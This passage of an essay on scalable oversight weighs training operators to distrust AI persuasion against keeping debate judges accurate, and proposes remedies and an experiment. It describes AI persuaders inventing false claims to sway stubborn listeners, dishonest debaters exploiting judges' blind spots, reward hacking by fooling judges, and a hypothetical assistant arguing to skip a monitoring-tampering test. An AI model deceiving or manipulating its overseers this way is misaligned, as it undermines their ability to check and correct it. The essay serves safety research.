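Jurors hear both sides, but they can acquit by default, just as an operator can always refuse a request. Papailiou and colleagues note that the New Jersey instruction might be an improvement for anyone who thinks convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. Operators have a similar reason to be strict, as the threshold example showed. A debate about a question of fact has no default answer, so if the judge doubts both sides equally, a warning that halves convictions in court need not halve the judge's accuracy.

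However, the training may not make operators doubt both debaters equally. Warnings about eyewitnesses count only against the side that relies on one. Similarly, if one AI argues that the company should give it more access and another argues against this, an operator who has learned to fear manipulation will probably doubt the first more. The operator would then be biased against granting access before the debate began. That may be the right policy for decisions about access, but it would make the verdicts poor training data.

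The results for AI judges apply most directly to debate. Gemini's results show that adding a list of manipulation techniques to a judge's instructions can reduce discrimination, and a developer could easily add such a list expecting it to help. However, Gemini rated single claims, not debates.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) is one of the few of these studies in which the persuader could adapt to its audience. The researchers rewarded models for changing a listener's belief, and compared a neutral listener with a stubborn one. After 100 training steps, the models' rate of using false information was 0.73 with the neutral listener and nearly 1 with the stubborn one. In one set of test games with stubborn listeners, the number of invented claims per game rose from about one to more than six. The models also became much better at changing the stubborn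 listener's belief, so stubbornness did not protect it.

These persuaders had no opponent to point out the inventions, as they would in a debate.

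## Ways to keep both safeguards

A company that wants cautious operators and responsive judges can keep general discounting and accept that debate will work less well, drop general discounting to protect debate, or limit the discounting so that it does less harm. People who write about operator training seldom discuss proposals for debate, and vice versa, so these positions are partly reconstructions.

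### Keep it, drop it or restrict it

Dassanayake and colleagues come closest to defending general discounting, since their course would tell employees not to trust the AI. They propose the course as protection against manipulation but don't claim that this protection justifies weakening debate. Someone who did claim that could argue that an operator's worst mistake may be irreversible, while a company that gives up on debate can still supervise its models in other ways. The loss would also be small on questions where debate adds little.

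Perhaps no one has argued in print for the opposite position, that companies should stop teaching operators to distrust AI because the teaching harms debate. Khan and colleagues report results that give it some support, but they don't draw that conclusion. The best argument for it is probably that warnings do so little. If a course barely protects operators, they lose almost no protection when a company drops it. But operators also talk to AI systems outside debates, where no opponent will correct what they hear, and a better course might protect them there.

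Most writers on judges' weaknesses propose remedies that would restrict discounting. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) suggests training judges and limiting how debaters may argue. Others propose checklists or juries. All of these writers had judges in mind, not operators, so it is an inference that their remedies would settle this conflict.

### Teaching judges what to ignore

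Liu and colleagues suggest a practical form of selective discounting, in which judges would assess each side's evidence, logic and answers to counterarguments before giving a verdict. The idea comes from the courts, where checklists have made different judges' decisions more alike. Those decisions are not necessarily more accurate, because everyone who uses a checklist may overlook whatever it leaves out. Liu and colleagues have not yet tried the method on debates.

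The main difficulty is that judges often misjudge the substance of arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 24 debates that its strongest AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Twelve were logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the information. Caring less about style would not help such a judge, and giving the losing debater's objection less weight would make its judgments worse.

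In six of the other twelve debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. A convenient interpretation is hard to classify as style or substance, so a rule about discounting style gives the judge little help.

Irving and Askell describe a similar failure in an informal debate between experts on theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so they never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem.

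Under selective discounting, operators also give full weight to checked evidence, but a few checks can mislead them. In one small experiment, AI debaters argued about the history of fictional countries, and an AI judge could ask a third model, which had the full description, yes-or-no questions about the facts. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
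|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, the same model as the debaters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Limited checking made both judges worse. Allowing twenty questions seems to have fixed this for the larger judge, but that result comes from only 39 debates. When the larger judge erred after asking questions, it was usually because the third model had contradicted a true or nearly true statement from the honest side. For example, the judge asked whether one government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the third model answered no. The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant from the dishonest side, then trusted that side more.

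A course in checking claims would therefore have to teach people which claims to check. If the verdict doesn't depend on a claim, confirming it should hardly sway the judge.

### Different people for the two jobs

If judges cannot grant access and operators never judge debates, a company can train each group to avoid the worst errors in its own job. It can give the course in scepticism only to operators, and it can select different kinds of people for each job.

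Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges", like the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, who were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Careful practice and teamwork improved their forecasts. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still helped one to two years later, so a short course might help judges too. A company might find good judges by comparing people's verdicts with those of experts, or of people who had more time to think.

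Selecting judges carefully may matter a great deal if debate amplifies their existing strengths and weaknesses. Irving and Askell thought that debate would make judges above some threshold of ability more accurate, because honest debaters would expose their biases. Below the threshold, debaters would win by exploiting those biases. They offered this only as an intuition, and the threshold may differ between questions. But if they are right, general discounting would do the most harm to judges just above the threshold, because it could push them below it.

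It is also unclear whether a good judge of one subject is a good judge of another. Bowman wanted to train judges on questions with known answers and rely on them for much harder ones, but he said whether their skill would transfer was a big open question. His group spent several months of careful work on debates between people. The judges reached about 84% accuracy but were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions.

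Separating debate verdicts from access decisions protects the server, but a bad argument that fools the judge still earns a reward, and the same model may later try it on operators. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. The separation also fails if operators grant access whenever the judge rules for the AI, because the judge is then making the access decision.

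### Actions that no argument can unlock

A company can instead leave operators' beliefs alone and rule out certain actions in advance. For instance, it might forbid anyone to switch off monitoring at an AI's request, however convincing the case. Refusing makes sense when doing nothing is safe. Irving and Askell believed it usually is, at least where long-term safety is at stake, because people facing a possibly catastrophic decision can delay and gather more data. They admitted exceptions, such as a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other.

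The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude gives the AI a similar rule. It lists a few hard constraints and instructs Claude to stay firm against seemingly compelling arguments for breaking them. Claude may grant that an argument is interesting and plausible and still decline.

The weakness of such rules is that somebody has to foresee the dangerous actions. If the AI makes gradual requests, as in Dassanayake and colleagues' scenario, a rule that forbids only the final step might come too late. The AI can also argue that the rule doesn't apply, for example because the company would be replacing a test, not skipping it. Whoever interprets the rule can be persuaded, so that person should not be the operator in the conversation. Rules also need to change from time to time. It would be reasonable to debate changes before a separate group, with a waiting period before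 any change takes effect.

### Trusting what has survived an opponent

An operator could also discount an AI's arguments only when no one has argued against them. This fits the evidence fairly well, since people who talked to a lone consultant became more confident but not more accurate.

Part of the reason, according to Khan and colleagues, is that when a consultant offers no evidence against its answer, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where people played every role, 52% of the mistakes in consultancies involved a judge who failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

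A judge who hears no evidence against an answer has more reason to trust it when an opponent was looking for that evidence. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and evidence against it exists if and only if it is wrong. A dishonest consultant hides that evidence 80% of the time. If the judge hears nothing against the answer, the probability that it is right is 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%. If an opponent would find and report the evidence 70% of the time, the same silence raises the probability to 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator might reasonably treat the same argument differently with and without an opponent.

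The policy fails without real opposition. If the opponent finds the evidence only 20% of the time, the judge is back at 56%. Two copies of a model may pursue the same outcome, and an AI that presents both sides of a question by itself is still a consultant. So before lifting the discount, an operator needs to know that the opponent could find a flaw, had a reason to report it and had a chance to reply. A company can establish most of that in advance by testing critics on arguments with planted errors.

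### Rewriting the rules of debate

A company can make it harder for debaters to mislead judges, instead of changing the judges themselves. Verified quotations and word limits already do this. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the most sustained attempt, which took place at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The researchers had people debate physics questions, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and rewrote the rules.

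Free-form debates worked badly even with clever, motivated judges. The table lists some of the dishonest debaters' methods and the changes made in response.

| Dishonest method | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Calling a question ambiguous and changing the subject | Each side breaks its answer into specific claims, and must concede or contest specific objections |
| Speaking first, setting up a false framework and filling it with true statements | Both sides answer at the same time |
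| Framing the debate with misleading claims | Debaters may argue about which answer is better overall |
| Using a word in two senses | Cross-examination |

Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier version of its opponent and quote the reply. Suppose a liar says there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar claims three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The liar lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first claim, or 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Either answer sounds fine alone, and the judge sees only the part of the argument under challenge.

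The honest debater can ask an earlier copy of the liar which range contains 5. That copy doesn't know which claim the honest debater will attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says the lower range, the upper range has only one prime. If it says both, the honest debater can show that the total counts 5 twice. Honest debaters also face a risk, because an opponent could ask something so obscure that an honest debater and its earlier copy give different answers.

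None of these changes requires a more suspicious judge. Another rule comes even closer to replacing training in scepticism. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that 25% of the mistakes in debates involved a judge who stopped after one round. It suggests making judges wait at least one more round after the first, or after any swing in their opinion, so that a judge who has just found an argument convincing has to hear the reply. This guards against hasty belief without asking the judge to discount arguments in general.

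An extra turn won't keep a judge safe indefinitely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the generator's reply helped the weakened judge, but that judge's verdicts still drifted from the truth about as fast as the stronger judge's did without a reply, and from a lower starting point. Rule changes only deal with tricks that somebody has already noticed. Barnes and Christiano ended up with no rule that worked against obfuscated arguments.

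### Allowing for errors that nobody has located

The UK AI Security Institute has proposed building the doubt into the debate. The 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people answer at most a small share, ε, of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

In the proposed protocol, Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob chooses a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and may replace a person's answer to any of them with whatever he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if she has an argument that still works without those answers. The judge answers every question as well as possible and doesn't discount anything. A judge who had also learned to distrust AI would add further doubt that the protocol doesn't account for.

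Suppose Alice's case needs a majority of 100 human judgements about studies of a drug, and 67 of the judgements are favourable. If ε is 2%, Bob may overwrite two of them, which lowers the favourable count to 65, still a majority. If her case were a proof that needed all 100 steps, overwriting one would defeat it.

But the post doesn't specify which questions the 2% is a share of. If it is a share of all the questions people normally answer, these hundred are a tiny fraction, so Bob could overwrite every one. If it is a share of the questions that come up in debates, Bob's power is limited, but the assumption about human error becomes much less believable, because trained debaters may steer towards the unusual questions that people get wrong.

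There is also no obvious way to measure ε where nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in the comments below the post is to raise it until the method stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The company would then be as cautious as it can be while still getting useful work done, but that may not be cautious enough.

### Juries that make different mistakes

In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposed debate-by-jury as a partial remedy for the same problem. Debaters can steer an argument towards one judge's blind spot, but this is harder when jurors have different blind spots. If the jurors share a bias, combining their verdicts can make the error worse.

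If seven jurors each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 29% of the time. A jury therefore does worse than a single juror on topics where most people lean away from the truth, and debaters who train against juries have an incentive to find those topics.

AI jurors are often far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors within panels of a single model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the usual formula for averaging correlated judgements, seven jurors with a correlation of 0.95 provide about as much information as one independent juror, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much as 1.35. Mixing model families did not restore independence when all the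 jurors had the same instructions. These judges were not hearing debates, but there is no obvious reason debates would make their errors less alike.

How a jury reaches its verdict also affects its accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority switched to the minority's wrong answer. They also found that people's accuracy barely changed after discussions with two AI models, one arguing for each answer.

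Graduates of one operator course may share its errors, so a jury of both trained and untrained people would probably make more varied mistakes. None of these studies tested such a mixture, and the untrained jurors would still share whatever biases most people have. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Another is limited expertise, which a jury of non-experts does little to address.

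### An AI argues that a safety test should be skipped

Suppose a company tests whether a new model tampers with its monitoring, and the model fails. An AI assistant tells an operator that the test is faulty because the scoring program counts deleting harmless temporary files as tampering. It cites six logs, explains the fault clearly, and recommends skipping the test so the model can launch on Friday.

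The company should send the assistant's claim about the test to debate, but not its request for action. A critic, preferably a different model with no stake in the launch, argues that the test is sound. The judge ignores the deadline and the assistant's confident tone, and asks each side for the log that best supports its case. Each side names one, and the dispute narrows to whether a deleted file was temporary or part of the monitoring record. The judge opens the log to check, and should also open a few logs at random, because the assistant chose its six logs itself.

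| | The test seems sound | The test seems faulty |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge does | Rules for the critic, who earns the reward | Rules for the assistant, which earns the reward |
| What the operator does | Keeps the failed result and blocks the launch | Blocks the launch and has engineers repair and rerun the test |

The operator blocks the launch either way, because the company has decided in advance that no argument from an AI can remove a safety test. The verdict still helps the company decide whether to repair the test. If the judge is 85% sure that the test is faulty, it is well worth repairing, but a 15% chance of releasing a model that tampers with its monitoring is far too high.

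An operator who simply distrusted the assistant would also block the launch, but would leave a broken test in place. That could be dangerous because the same program might miss real tampering, and an assistant that reported this would be giving the operator vital information. Because the launch rule is fixed, the operator can safely take the report seriously.

Two problems remain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The judge may therefore be reading the kind of log that people misread, and 85% confidence may be too high. The paper also warns that people can combine correct research into an overconfident assessment of safety. If the assistant found real faults in five tests in a row, the company would have little evidence that the model was safe, even if every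 verdict were right. The rule should therefore keep each test on the list until a working replacement exists.

### The missing experiment

Most of these remedies depend on how people judge debates after training, so an experiment should compare three kinds of preparation. One group of judges would get a lesson on an unrelated topic, equal in length to the other groups' training. A second would get a general warning that AI can be persuasive and shouldn't be trusted. A third would get selective training, in which they practise on both sound and misleading arguments, receive feedback, and are reminded that a persuasive claim may still be true. Half of each group would then judge debates and half would judge consultancies.

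The experimenters would also vary who uses the rhetoric, with only the true side using it in some sessions, only the false side in others, and neither in the rest. A consultant has no opponent, so in consultancies the equivalent is rhetoric only when the consultant is right, only when it is wrong, or never. In debates, the opponent should be able to see the rhetoric and reply to it, unlike in Liu and colleagues' study.

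Irving and Askell's advice on choosing questions applies here. The experimenters must know the answers, the false answers must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check some facts. They also warned against using inexperienced debaters, because honest debaters might win only until the dishonest ones improve.

To make the two formats comparable, each session should concern a claim that the judge accepts or rejects, with half of the claims true. In a debate, one side argues for the claim and the other against it. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes applying signal detection theory to debate judges, and the experiment should report discrimination, as d′, separately from response bias. If H is the share of true claims accepted, F is the share of false claims accepted, and z is the conversion into standard deviations used for d′, response bias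 is

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A positive c means the judge is reluctant to accept claims. In the opening example of ten true and ten false claims, c is −0.29 for the untrained judge and +0.29 for the reluctant one, but both have the same d′.

Varying which side uses rhetoric would show what judges had learned. Selective training has worked if they do better when the false side uses rhetoric and no worse when the true side does. If they improve in the first case by as much as they get worse in the second, they have only learned to penalise rhetoric. When neither side uses rhetoric, there is none to resist, so any decline in judges' ability to tell which side is right is harm from the training with no benefit to offset it.

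The experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 73% at the 5% significance level requires about 520 single judgements per group, or 3,120 for the six combinations of training and format. With groups of 92, the size of Carro and colleagues' debate group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. Testing whether training has a different effect in debate than in consultancy would take about 1,040 judgements per group if the two effects differ by eight points. Comparing placements of rhetoric within each group would take even more.

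Each person could judge several sessions, but verdicts from the same person tend to be similar, so more verdicts are needed. If each person gives six verdicts and the correlation between them is 0.1, it takes 780 verdicts from 130 people to match 520 independent ones. A company that trains frontier models can afford this.

The experimenters should also test the same people as operators. After the judging, an AI could ask each person for access that the rules forbid, and the experimenters could record who grants it. A course that improved refusals without lowering d′ in debates would have kept both safeguards, at least against debaters who had not yet trained against its graduates. To test whether the result holds after such training, the experimenters could train an AI judge to imitate each group's verdicts, train debaters against each imitation, and then have the people judge those debaters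 again.
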